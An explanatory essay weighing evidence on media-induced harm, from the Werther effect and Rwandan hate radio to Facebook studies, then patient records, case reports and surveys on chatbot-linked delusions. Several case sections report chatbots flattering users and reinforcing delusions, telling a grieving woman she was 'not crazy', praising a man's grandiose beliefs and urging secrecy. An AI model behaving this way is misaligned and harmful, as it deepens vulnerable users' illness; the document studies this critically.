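Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) ends with the hero's suicide, and Leipzig banned it in 1775 for fear that readers would copy him. Historians have confirmed very few such deaths. In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips named imitative suicide the "Werther effect" and looked for it in national statistics. For each of 33 suicides that the *New York Times* reported on its front page between 1947 and 1968, he compared the number of suicides in the United States after the story with the number at the same time of year in neighbouring years. The number was higher than expected after 26 of the stories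 and lower after seven. If the stories had no effect, chance would produce at least that many increases less than once in a thousand times.

This looks like harm from content, because Americans read newspapers all year round and only the front page changed. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the later research in 2020 and found that suicides rose by about 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, while general reporting about suicide had no measurable effect. In 1987, Vienna's newspapers began to report suicides on the city's underground more briefly and less dramatically. Suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year. People in Vienna were still reading newspapers, though the numbers were small and something else may have changed too.

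A front-page report of a suicide can do harm without arguing for suicide, because it may offer an example to someone already close to acting. But national statistics cannot show that the people who died had read the story.

### The War of the Worlds

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, a novel about a Martian invasion. Much of the broadcast imitated live news. A dance band played, an announcer broke in to report explosions on Mars, and the band came back. Humanities' *The Fake News of Orson Welles* (2018) quotes a scholar who thinks these returns to the music made listeners feel that more time had passed than really had. The programme opened with an ordinary introduction to a play, but anyone who tuned in late missed it.

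The standard account of what followed is *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) reconstructs the study's origins from archives. Frank Stanton, a researcher at CBS, wrote a questionnaire on the night of the broadcast, and interviewers started work the next morning. Herta Herzog then held long interviews with frightened listeners. The book drew on national surveys and, according to PsyBlog's *Invasion From Mars*, 135 interviews in New Jersey. Time's *Radio* reported the Princeton researchers' estimates that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened.

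In Slate (2013), Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that there was almost no panic. A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that evening. Only 2% were listening to Welles, and none of those listeners described it as a news broadcast. Cantril relied heavily on a survey that put the audience at more than twice any other measure, but it was taken six weeks later, after newspapers had made the broadcast famous. He also treated people who said they were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" as if they had panicked. His researchers asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of anyone brought in because of the broadcast. *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) puts the number of Americans who fled outside at fewer than 50, on a generous reading.

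According to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, the historian A. Brad Schwartz concluded that Cantril deliberately oversampled frightened listeners and ignored survey data from people who knew the play was fiction. Interviewing frightened people is a sensible way to learn how they reasoned, but it can't show how many of them there were.

The telephone survey also has limits. Only about 100 of the 5,000 households (2%) were listening to the play, and although none of them took it for news, the true share of listeners who did could still be up to about 3%. Anyone who believed the invasion was real might also not have stayed on the line to answer questions. So some listeners were probably fooled, but there is no good evidence of lasting harm, and little harm to attribute to either the broadcast's words or radio itself.

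Whatever fright the 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds" caused came from its content. A much larger audience was listening to the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen on a rival network at the same hour and came to no harm. Radio did make the play more credible, because listeners had learned to trust news bulletins. Afterwards the head of the federal communications regulator got the networks to agree informally not to use fictional news flashes again, but he didn't ask anyone to listen for fewer hours.

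### Hate radio in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide provides much stronger evidence. In 1994 Hutu extremists led the killing of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. A popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to estimate how many people took part because of its broadcasts.

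He relied on the country's hills, which can block the signal to one village while a similar village nearby gets a clear one. He calculated reception in 1,065 villages from the terrain and the positions of two transmitters, then compared villages within the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for violence. Full reception increased that number by 62 to 69% compared with no reception. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the station.

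Yanagizawa-Drott also repeated the analysis for Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, and found that its reception had no measurable effect on violence. He takes this as a sign that access to radio did not affect the violence by itself. In this literature, his comparison comes closest to varying the content while keeping the medium the same.

The two stations differed in more than their message. Listeners found RTLM credible and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda, which was largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide. On the morning after the president's assassination, it apparently played only classical music. If few people listened to Radio Rwanda or trusted it, it would have had little effect whatever it broadcast. The comparison is evidence that radio doesn't lead to killing regardless of what it broadcasts, which hardly anyone doubted, but it doesn't show that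 leaflets with the same words would have worked as well as a broadcast.

Radio itself may have added to the harm done by RTLM's broadcasts, because it can reach everyone at once. Participation in militia attacks didn't rise while only a small part of a village could hear RTLM, but rose sharply once most of it could, though the estimates behind the sharp rise are imprecise. People may have been readier to join when they knew that their neighbours had heard the same call. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes roughly 22,000 additional militia members to the broadcasts, and about 16,000 of those to reception in nearby villages, presumably through recruitment and word of mouth.

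Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Danning, who summarises his critique in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the free-speech campaign group FIRE, questions whether RTLM contributed much at all. He objects that people in villages with reception did not necessarily listen, and he found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages left out of the calculation. On average, only about a third of households owned a radio. The political scientist Scott Straus had noted earlier that there were powerful anecdotes about the station but little sustained analysis of its effects. His interviews with perpetrators suggested that RTLM set off a limited number of attacks and mainly influenced local leaders.

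If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is roughly right, the harm came from the content, and the medium's reach made it worse. This was not mass delusion, because a listener who concluded that he could kill and loot without punishment, and might be killed if he refused, had understood his situation correctly.

### Facebook arrives, and people switch it off

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, expanded to other colleges a few at a time, and opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed. This method removes the effects of fixed differences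 between colleges and of anything that affected all students alike. It assumes that, without Facebook's arrival, mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The researchers equate this with an increase in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was strongest among students whose background already put them at high risk of mental illness. The survey covered depression, anxiety and eating disorders but not delusions or hallucinations.

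Braghieri and colleagues favour social comparison as the explanation for the harm, in which students see classmates at parties and feel their own lives fall short. Students who lived off campus, and so were more likely to miss the parties, suffered more. After Facebook arrived, students thought their classmates drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. Their beliefs about drug use did not change. At the time, drinking was common on Facebook profiles and pictures of drug use were very rare, which suggests students were responding to what they saw.

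By the definitions used here, social comparison is harm from content if duller posts would have done less damage over the same hours, even if nobody lied or argued for anything. But Braghieri and colleagues could not change the posts, so they infer the role of social comparison from who suffered and what those people believed.

They also looked for harm from disruptive use, which is closer to harm from the medium, and found no significant evidence of it. The test was weak because it rested mainly on a question about whether the internet or computer games had affected students' academic work. A student who stayed up until three but still passed her exams could have answered no. The share who reported a problem rose by about 5%, which could have been due to chance.

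In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. Their reported well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users, found smaller gains in emotional state after about six weeks away, of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Braghieri and colleagues point out that participants in such experiments know which group they are in, and that the main sample in the 2018 study included only people who would leave for $102 or less. The results therefore exclude anyone who depended on Facebook too much to accept that amount.

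Studies of a medium's arrival and studies of deactivation both measure the medium together with its usual content. Facebook brought college students party photographs, evenings in front of a screen and the habit of checking the site, and deactivating an account removes all of these at once. In the invented example of chatbot use, such a study would compare brief use of a cautious chatbot with open-ended use of an affirming one, and find 7 additional cases. It would not look at brief use of the affirming chatbot or open-ended use of the cautious one, so it could not show whether a more cautious chatbot alone, or shorter use alone, would have prevented those cases.

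The benefit of leaving Facebook also depends on what people do instead, so leaving it for dinner with friends may help more than leaving it for television. Braghieri and colleagues cite evidence from Italy that links faster internet access to more mental disorders among young adults. Broadband carries no particular message, but people use it to view content, so the link may not be an effect of the medium alone.

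A researcher could separate the effects of content and medium by keeping the site the same and changing the posts. Facebook's researchers did this for a week in 2012, when they hid some positive or negative posts from almost 690,000 users without asking them. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote very slightly fewer positive words. A week's choice of words is a poor measure of illness, but this design isolates the effect of content, which studies of a site's arrival or of deactivating accounts cannot do.

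### Social media and psychosis

No comparable research exists for psychosis. Yang and Crespi found only case studies on it for their 2025 review. Across a wider group of conditions, including narcissism, eating disorders and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance), they found that people affected used social media more heavily. Either the heavier use or the condition could have come first.

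The review's explanation, "delusion amplification by social media", is largely about the medium. Someone unsure of who they are can build a false identity online and keep it up because they rarely meet people face to face who would see through it. This is plausible and doesn't depend on any particular post. But followers' praise for the false identity is content, and the review could not separate its effect from that of the lack of face-to-face contact. Bokhari and colleagues describe the review as proposing mechanisms by which online environments may amplify such processes, which fairly describes how far the evidence goes.

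Alaina Burns runs a day programme for people with schizophrenia in Los Angeles. In UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It's making schizophrenia harder to treat*, she describes how a man who believes that the CIA is recruiting him may find coded messages in marketing emails. She also thinks the internet can supply the delusion itself, as when someone comes to believe that celebrities are writing posts just for him. The emails and posts in these examples can be harmless, but a person looking for a sign will find one if he reads enough of them. Burns doesn't compare her patients with patients who stay offline, so her experience suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is.

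### QAnon and the number of believers

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that powerful liberals abuse children to extract a substance that grants immortality, and that Donald Trump is secretly fighting them. It spread through sites such as 4chan and Facebook. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks why nobody invented a diagnosis of "social media psychosis" in response. One reason is that the label "conspiracy theory" already existed and seemed to fit better. Another is that the community clause exempts a shared belief like QAnon, but not an equally wild belief that only one person holds.

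The exemption reflects a real difference in most cases. Alexander argues that strange ideas can spread through a large group, even among healthy people, because most people believe what their friends believe. A woman's friends and reading are enough to explain why she believes in QAnon, but if she believes that the postman is controlling her through the radiator, and nobody else has ever thought so, we have to look for the explanation in her.

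The number of people who share a belief is evidence of how someone came to hold it, not part of the illness. For example, some people who believe that organised groups are following them, a belief known as "gangstalking", post videos of their supposed pursuers on YouTube, where others with similar beliefs can find them. Bokhari and colleagues caution that the believers in these videos have not been clinically diagnosed. But if one of them did have a delusion, finding a thousand sympathisers online would be unlikely to cure it.

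The groups aren't sharply separated either. Bokhari and colleagues cite research finding that people more prone to delusional thinking were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and slower to revise their beliefs. A popular conspiracy theory may therefore attract some people who are close to illness along with many who are not.

Chatbots make a solitary belief weaker evidence of illness. A user may trust a chatbot as people ordinarily trust friends or newspapers, and end up with a belief that no other human being holds. Alexander asks what we should say when a thousand believers are one person and 999 instances of ChatGPT. I would say that he has consulted one source many times, and that his belief might be an ordinary mistake. The difference between him and a QAnon believer is largely a matter of classification. The difference is real for someone who also hears voices,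 can't think in order and keeps producing new delusions on unrelated subjects. Alexander expects fewer of these signs in the second partner in a folie à deux, who has simply absorbed someone else's delusion. The signs would be a better guide than the number of believers for chatbot users too.

Whether a belief is shared with other people also affects the harm it does. A QAnon believer may lose old friends but gains new ones, and she can't change the theory much without persuading them. A man who discusses his theory only with a chatbot has no other believers to persuade, so the theory can change every night.

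### What carries over to chatbots

Like novels and Facebook, chatbots can take up hours that people would otherwise spend asleep or with others. The deactivation experiments suggest that getting some of those hours back helps the average user a little, but an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Alexander describes people prone to bipolar disorder who feel less tired after losing a night's sleep, until they stop sleeping and become manic. A survey of ordinary students would include too few of them to change the results much. The Facebook study is consistent with a larger effect on vulnerable people, since students at the highest predicted risk of mental illness had the largest increase in treatment for depression.

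Easy confirmation also carries over, though it is older than the internet. Antenna's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) mentions one woman who reported seeing people run screaming down her street during Welles's broadcast, and another who said her town was suddenly deserted. Such stories were often exaggerated. Still, someone who already believes in an invasion can take either a crowded street or an empty one as proof of it.

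Print and radio could not respond to a person's doubts, however. Herzog's interviews led her to the idea of "checking up", and the best-known finding of Cantril's book was that some listeners had the critical ability to test the broadcast against other evidence. A listener could, for example, turn the dial and hear a ventriloquist on another station. A chatbot user can put his doubts to the chatbot itself. The reply may correct him, or it may give him a new reason to believe, tailored to the doubt he has just expressed.

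## What do patient records show about AI-linked delusions?

Doctors who treat psychosis have begun to record how their patients used chatbots, and in a few cases they have read the conversations. Unlike most press reports, these records describe people a psychiatrist has examined. But they include only what the doctor asked about and wrote down.

### Four roles for a chatbot

Patients' notes can mention ChatGPT for different reasons. In 2026 Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous published a typology in *The Lancet Digital Health* that sorts cases by the part the chatbot played in the illness.

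A chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who was healthy before. Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* describes a father with no psychiatric history who asked a chatbot about the number pi. Over more than 300 hours of conversation, he and the chatbot built a system of mathematics that was supposed to alter reality. An amplifier worsens symptoms the person already had, as when a woman in the early stages of psychosis turns to a chatbot that agrees with her distorted beliefs.

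A chatbot is a co-author when it helps to develop a harmful story until the story becomes a reason to act. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous mentions a British teenager who got into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his claim to be an assassin. A chatbot is the object when the delusion is about the chatbot. Lehrer's example is a man whose closest attachment was to a ChatGPT persona. When he lost access to it, he grieved for it as part of his delusion.

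We can't tell from these roles whether the chatbot's words or the pattern of use did the harm. The woman in the amplifier example got worse because of what the chatbot wrote. Torous gives another amplifier example, a patient who manages an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and they withdraw from other people. A doctor could correctly record both as amplifier cases, but only the second gives much reason to limit night-time use. In the object role, the chatbot comes closest to being only the theme of the delusion, but a man who believes his chatbot is alive may also have spent months talking to it.

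### The Vanderbilt records

The largest study to apply the typology began because clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues searched for words related to AI in the progress notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care. The notes dated from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026. The team kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two of the researchers read the notes and discarded chance matches, leaving 73 patients.

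In 28 of these, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. The two readers agreed on 86% of classifications, and a third reader settled the rest.

Among the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, the researchers judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), the object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining case did not fit any of these roles. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis.

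The number of catalysts is low partly because Bergson and colleagues reserved the role for people who were "previously healthy", and 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. At least 14 of those 25 must have been in their first psychotic episode, so doctors had presumably treated many of them for something else, such as depression. Torous describes a catalyst more loosely, as a chatbot that triggers psychosis in someone with no history of psychotic illness, and an amplifier as one that worsens symptoms in patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions.

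Only 11 of the 28 patients had a documented history of psychosis, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. The readers may have seen signs in the notes that these patients' symptoms began before the chatbot use, which would make "amplifier" a reasonable description. But "rarely a catalyst" is a judgement about when an illness started, based on notes written after the illness had become obvious.

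The absence of chatbot co-authors from the records is even less informative, because a chatbot co-authors a delusion over many turns of dialogue, and doctors seldom copy a patient's conversations into a progress note. The researchers say that studies with chat logs are needed to show how the harm comes about.

### Patients with no recorded chatbot use

The 28 patients who had AI-themed delusions but no recorded chatbot use help separate the effect of the theme from the effect of using a chatbot. They attended the same hospital in the same years as the patients who used chatbots. If chatbots only supply a theme for delusions, the two groups should otherwise be similar.

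Of the patients whose chatbot use had made them worse, 61% were in their first episode, compared with eight of the 28 patients without recorded use (29%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred. Among the patients with harmless chatbot use, three of 17 (18%) were in their first episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

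Age could also explain much of the gap. The median age was 27.5 in the group with harmful use and 36.5 in the group with no recorded use. Psychotic disorders often begin in the late teens or twenties, and younger people use chatbots more, so we would expect young patients to be both in a first episode and using ChatGPT even if neither affected the other.

Doctors may also have questioned the two groups differently. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, the family and hospital staff look for whatever changed in the previous weeks, and they may well discover the chatbot use. If a man who has had schizophrenia for fifteen years says that an AI controls him, his doctor may adjust the medication without asking whether he uses a chatbot.

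Even if the difference is real, reverse causation could explain it. The study can't rule that out, because its first group was defined as people whom chatbot use had made worse. It has no group of similar patients who used a chatbot just as much and whose doctors were waiting to see what happened.

Delusions about AI also appear in court records. In *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, Hudon and Pagé (2026) found 29 Quebec decisions about people with psychotic disorders whose delusions involved AI or related technology. They did not require that the person had used a chatbot. In 15 cases the whole delusion was built around AI, for example because the person believed AI was directing their actions, and in the other 14 AI was a detail in a broader delusion.

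Violence was somewhat more common when AI was central (12 of 15 cases, against 8 of 14), but chance could easily explain the gap. Courts see people because of what they have done, so we can learn little from the high overall rate of violence. Hudon and Pagé conclude that clinicians should pay more attention to whether a patient takes medication and recognises the illness than to how new the theme is. That seems right for judging danger, but it leaves open whether talking to a chatbot made any of these people ill.

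### Before and after GPT-4o

Twenty-four of the 28 harmful-use cases followed the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024, more than a constant rate would have produced. The search covered about 40.5 months, of which about 23.1 came after the release. If cases had arrived at a constant rate, the expected number after the release would be

28 × 23.1 / 40.5 ≈ 16.

The rate rose from 0.23 cases a month to 1.04, about four and a half times as high. If the rate had stayed constant, there would be only about a 1 in 800 chance of seeing 24 or more cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

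But nobody should expect a constant rate, because ChatGPT had no users at all until the end of November 2022 and about 800 million a week by late 2025. Suppose that use grew in a straight line from zero and that each month of use always carried the same risk. The amount of use accumulated by any date would then grow with the square of the time since the start. The 17.4 months before GPT-4o would contain (17.4 / 40.5)² ≈ 18% of all the use in the period, and the expected number of cases after the release would be

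28 × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 23.

The actual number was 24. Steady growth in use is therefore enough to explain the figures, even if GPT-4o was no more harmful than earlier models. Use did not actually grow in a straight line, and we don't know exactly how it grew among patients in Tennessee, but the calculation shows that we can learn little about a particular model from the 24 cases.

Doctors also grew more alert to chatbot delusions as press reports of them became common in 2025. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and OpenAI introduced GPT-5 well before the search period ended, so some of the later patients may have been talking to another company's chatbot or to a newer model.

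If GPT-4o caused a rise in cases, the rise should be larger than the growth in chatbot use and should shrink when people move to a less flattering model. Patients with AI-themed delusions but no recorded chatbot use could help measure doctors' awareness, since a doctor who has read about AI psychosis will probably record both these cases and those involving chatbot use more often. If both groups grew at the same pace after May 2024, awareness would be the better explanation. Bergson and colleagues split the cases into before and after that date only for patients with recorded chatbot use.

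### A woman who fell ill twice

Individual cases have an advantage over a search of thousands of files, because someone may have read the chats. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, Ms A, who worked in medicine and understood how language models operate. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

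She started using GPT-4o after an on-call shift had left her 36 hours short of sleep. Along with ordinary questions, she asked it whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another night awake pressing the chatbot to unlock information about him, and told it to use "magical realism energy". At first it warned that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and described emerging tools for "digital resurrection". As she grew more convinced, the chatbot told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

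A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered on an antipsychotic, cariprazine, and went home after seven days. Three months later, after resuming long conversations with ChatGPT, she was back in the hospital. Because several other things had also changed, the case is weaker evidence about the chatbot's role than an experiment in which a doctor takes a drug away, gives it again and sees the symptoms return.

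| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36 hours short, then another night awake | Medication at bedtime as needed | Little sleep during air travel |
| Stimulant (methylphenidate) | Taking it | Withheld | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant (venlafaxine) | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |
| Chatbot use | Intensive, with GPT-4o | Not reported | Extensive, with GPT-5 |
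| Replies | Encouraged the belief | Not reported | Mostly did not encourage it |

Sleep loss can trigger mania, as can stimulants and antidepressants in people prone to it. Stopping an antipsychotic soon after a first episode makes a relapse more likely. Any of these could have brought the illness back without a chatbot. The patient's hospital doctors thought she might have bipolar disorder, and she said she had long been prone to magical thinking.

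In the first episode, she lost sleep at work before she opened the chatbot, so the chatbot did not cause the initial sleep loss, though it may have contributed to the second night awake. She also introduced the idea that she was supposed to find something. The logs show that the chatbot's replies reinforced this idea over the following hours, and Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped to form the delusion in a way that a television could not have.

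The chatbot's replies alone do not easily explain the second episode. Ms A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her doctors say that the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. They take this as evidence that the role of chatbots was coincidental. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because she already had the belief about her brother, and a relapse may need much less encouragement than a first episode. Replies from GPT-4o could have helped to create a delusion that later returned on its own.

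López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that Karthik Sarma, one of Ms A's doctors, finds it unclear in such cases whether chatbot use leads to the illness or the illness leads to chatbot use. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares heavy chatbot use to the frequent showers one of his patients takes when manic, which are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. He also says a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. His group at the University of California, San Francisco is asking patients for their chat logs to compare them with the course of each patient's illness.

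### A man with no psychiatric history

In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists published a case without most of the complicating factors in Ms A's. The patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, and he took no medication or illegal drugs. He had been using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, including his master's thesis. About three months before his hospital admission, he uploaded roughly 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him so much that he began writing to the chatbot far more.

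Over the next few weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement dating back to the beginning of the universe. He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. The chatbot praised these ideas, linked them to the news and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He wrote to politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. His doctors eventually diagnosed a manic episode with psychosis.

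This is probably the strongest single case for harm from content. The man's smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night, which does not fit well with the common explanation that people stay up with a chatbot until they become manic. But his family remembered him sleeping less than usual on a trip eight weeks before the admission, when he was already elated and talkative. His intense chatbot use had begun some weeks before that trip.

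He was also under strain. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. A young adult under stress can have a first episode of mania with no chatbot involved. His psychiatrists admit that they can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they agree with him that it played a causal part. One of them had warned of such delusions in 2023. Their reading may still be right, but other doctors might have put more weight on the family illnesses.

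His recovery is hard to interpret. He never took the antipsychotic the hospital prescribed, and on the ward he kept writing to ChatGPT, which still confirmed his ideas. He left after five days, having worked out what to say to the staff. By his own later account, he was still psychotic. Three weeks later the delusions had gone, so the affirming replies were evidently not enough to keep the illness going for good. Seven months after he left hospital he had a full-time job and no symptoms, which fits either a single episode that the chatbot provoked or a long gap between two episodes of bipolar disorder.

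*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another patient, whose psychosis followed drug use, and treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause. Most published cases resemble his and Ms A's more than the Danish student's.

### What Danish doctors wrote down

When the student arrived at the emergency department, he mentioned that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about this. The connection came to light about six months after he left hospital, when he read a newspaper article about such delusions. The article said its reporter had found no Danish cases, and he contacted the reporter. A search of his hospital notes might have found one passing remark about ChatGPT.

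For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to PsyPost. The researchers found 181 notes, on 126 patients, that mentioned a chatbot. Chatbot use might have harmed 38 of those patients, and it seemed to have worsened delusions in 11 of the 38. Searches of notes miss cases.

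Only about one patient in 430 had notes that mentioned a chatbot. Even if only a tenth of the 54,000 patients had ever used one, which is surely too low an estimate, doctors recorded it for about one user in 43. Østergaard calls the findings the tip of the iceberg in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, and he is probably right that many cases went unnoticed. But the unrecorded users will include a great many who came to no harm, because doctors have little reason to note ordinary chatbot use. The 38 patients are 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot, but that percentage is almost no help in estimating how risky chatbots are for psychiatric patients in general.

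Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries about potentially harmful use became clearly more frequent over time. Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology, so the Danish review has the same weakness as the Vanderbilt study. In both, doctors who knew their patients sometimes concluded that a chatbot had made a delusion worse. The old reports on radio and the internet usually did not include such a judgment.

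### A survey of young adults

Researchers can avoid the gaps in medical notes by asking people directly. Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, conducted through a website that pays people to take part in research. It analyses 952 of the responses. Each person filled in a 21-item screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis, and 28% scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. Most of these people will never become psychotic. A high score means only that a clinician who examined them would be more likely than usual to find a real risk.

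In the whole sample, 89% had used generative AI, and people at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried it. But among those who had, 22% of the 241 at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the 605 at low risk. The users at elevated risk were also about twice as likely to say they regarded AI as a therapist (46% against 22%).

Session length hardly differed between the groups. Thirteen per cent of users at elevated risk and 10% of the rest typically spent more than half an hour at a time, a gap that could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists long use among the differences. The question also can't test whether very long sessions are dangerous, because it puts Ms A, who stayed up all night, in the same category as someone who chats for forty minutes.

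Buck and Maheux also wrote a new questionnaire about delusion-like experiences with AI. Among users at elevated risk, 25% agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of other users. Users at elevated risk were also more likely to agree that they had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI (18% compared with 4%).

These answers do not show that AI gave anyone these beliefs. The screening questionnaire covers early symptoms of psychosis, including suspicious and odd beliefs, and the new one covers similar beliefs involving AI, so a suspicious person will tend to agree with both. Some statements in the new questionnaire describe getting information from AI about one's enemies, while others describe enemies using AI as a weapon, which a person could believe without using AI themselves. People who agreed with one kind tended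 to agree with the other, and the researchers combined them all in one score. The survey therefore can't separate beliefs that involve using AI from beliefs that are only about AI, though it is the only study here with enough people to try.

Because participants answered the survey only once, it also can't show whether heavy use or the symptoms came first, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge. It adds to the hospital studies by suggesting that conversations about secret messages and hidden enemies are fairly common among young people who have never been in a psychiatric ward. Most of these conversations presumably end without a breakdown.

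### How common are AI-linked delusions?

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten made an early estimate from a survey of his readers. He asked 4,156 people, who did not know the subject in advance, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends, which he took to be about 150 people each. The readers reported 77 cases, so the rate was

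77 / (4,156 × 150) = 77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000.

Because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, Alexander treated this as a yearly figure and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. Of the 60 people he could classify from the descriptions, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 others had major risk factors such as drug use, and 16 had odd ideas but no clear psychosis. Only six, a tenth of the total, had become fully psychotic with no known history or risk factor, which gives a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

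He checked the method by asking how many people close to his readers were identical twins or were called Michael, and the answers were close to the true rates. This is a good test of whether people can count their acquaintances, but psychosis is harder to know about than a name. A colleague may hide it, and a friend may not know about an earlier episode. The strict estimate also rests on only six descriptions, written mostly by people who aren't doctors, and a count of six is compatible with a true value from about two to thirteen.

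Torous, who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he started reading about AI psychosis in the news, but the Harvard Gazette reports that it never came. He calls AI's role as a catalyst "very rare". This is compatible with the increase that the Vanderbilt clinicians noticed, because their whole medical centre recorded only 28 cases in 40 months. The study does not give the share of the centre's mental health patients who had a psychotic disorder, but if it was 3%, about one in 230 of those patients would have had a recorded case. A specialist with 300 such patients would then have seen one or two cases over the 40 months.

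The published rates look closer together than they are, because each divides by a different group of people.

| Estimate | Who counts as a case | Out of whom | Period | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychotic patients with notes of harmful chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | 40 months | 13 |
| Danish notes review | Patients with notes of worsened delusions | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Under three years | 20 |
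| Alexander, loose | Anyone whose acquaintance noticed signs | About 623,400 acquaintances | About a year | 12, rounded to 10 |
| Alexander, strict | The same, but newly psychotic with no known risk factor | About 623,400 acquaintances | About a year | 1 |

Vanderbilt's 13 and Alexander's 12 are similar by coincidence. Vanderbilt's figure is a rate among people who were already receiving mental health care, while Alexander's is a rate among the general public, most of whom are not. Bergson and colleagues also compare their rate with OpenAI's weekly estimate, which is a rate among everyone who used ChatGPT that week.

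The Danish figures allow a fairer comparison because the region's psychiatric services serve a known population of about 1.4 million. Eleven patients with worsened delusions come to 0.8 per 100,000 residents over the whole period. Alexander's loose estimate for a single year is more than ten times as high. Some of the gap must come from cases that Danish doctors never recorded, like the student's, and some from people in Alexander's survey who became strange but never needed a hospital.

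None of these numbers shows whether more people are becoming psychotic than before. Even a count of all new cases in a population might not show a small increase. If 30 people in 100,000 become psychotic in an ordinary year, a region of 1.4 million would have about 420 new cases. Alexander's strict estimate would add 14, but chance alone would often move the total up or down by 20 or more.

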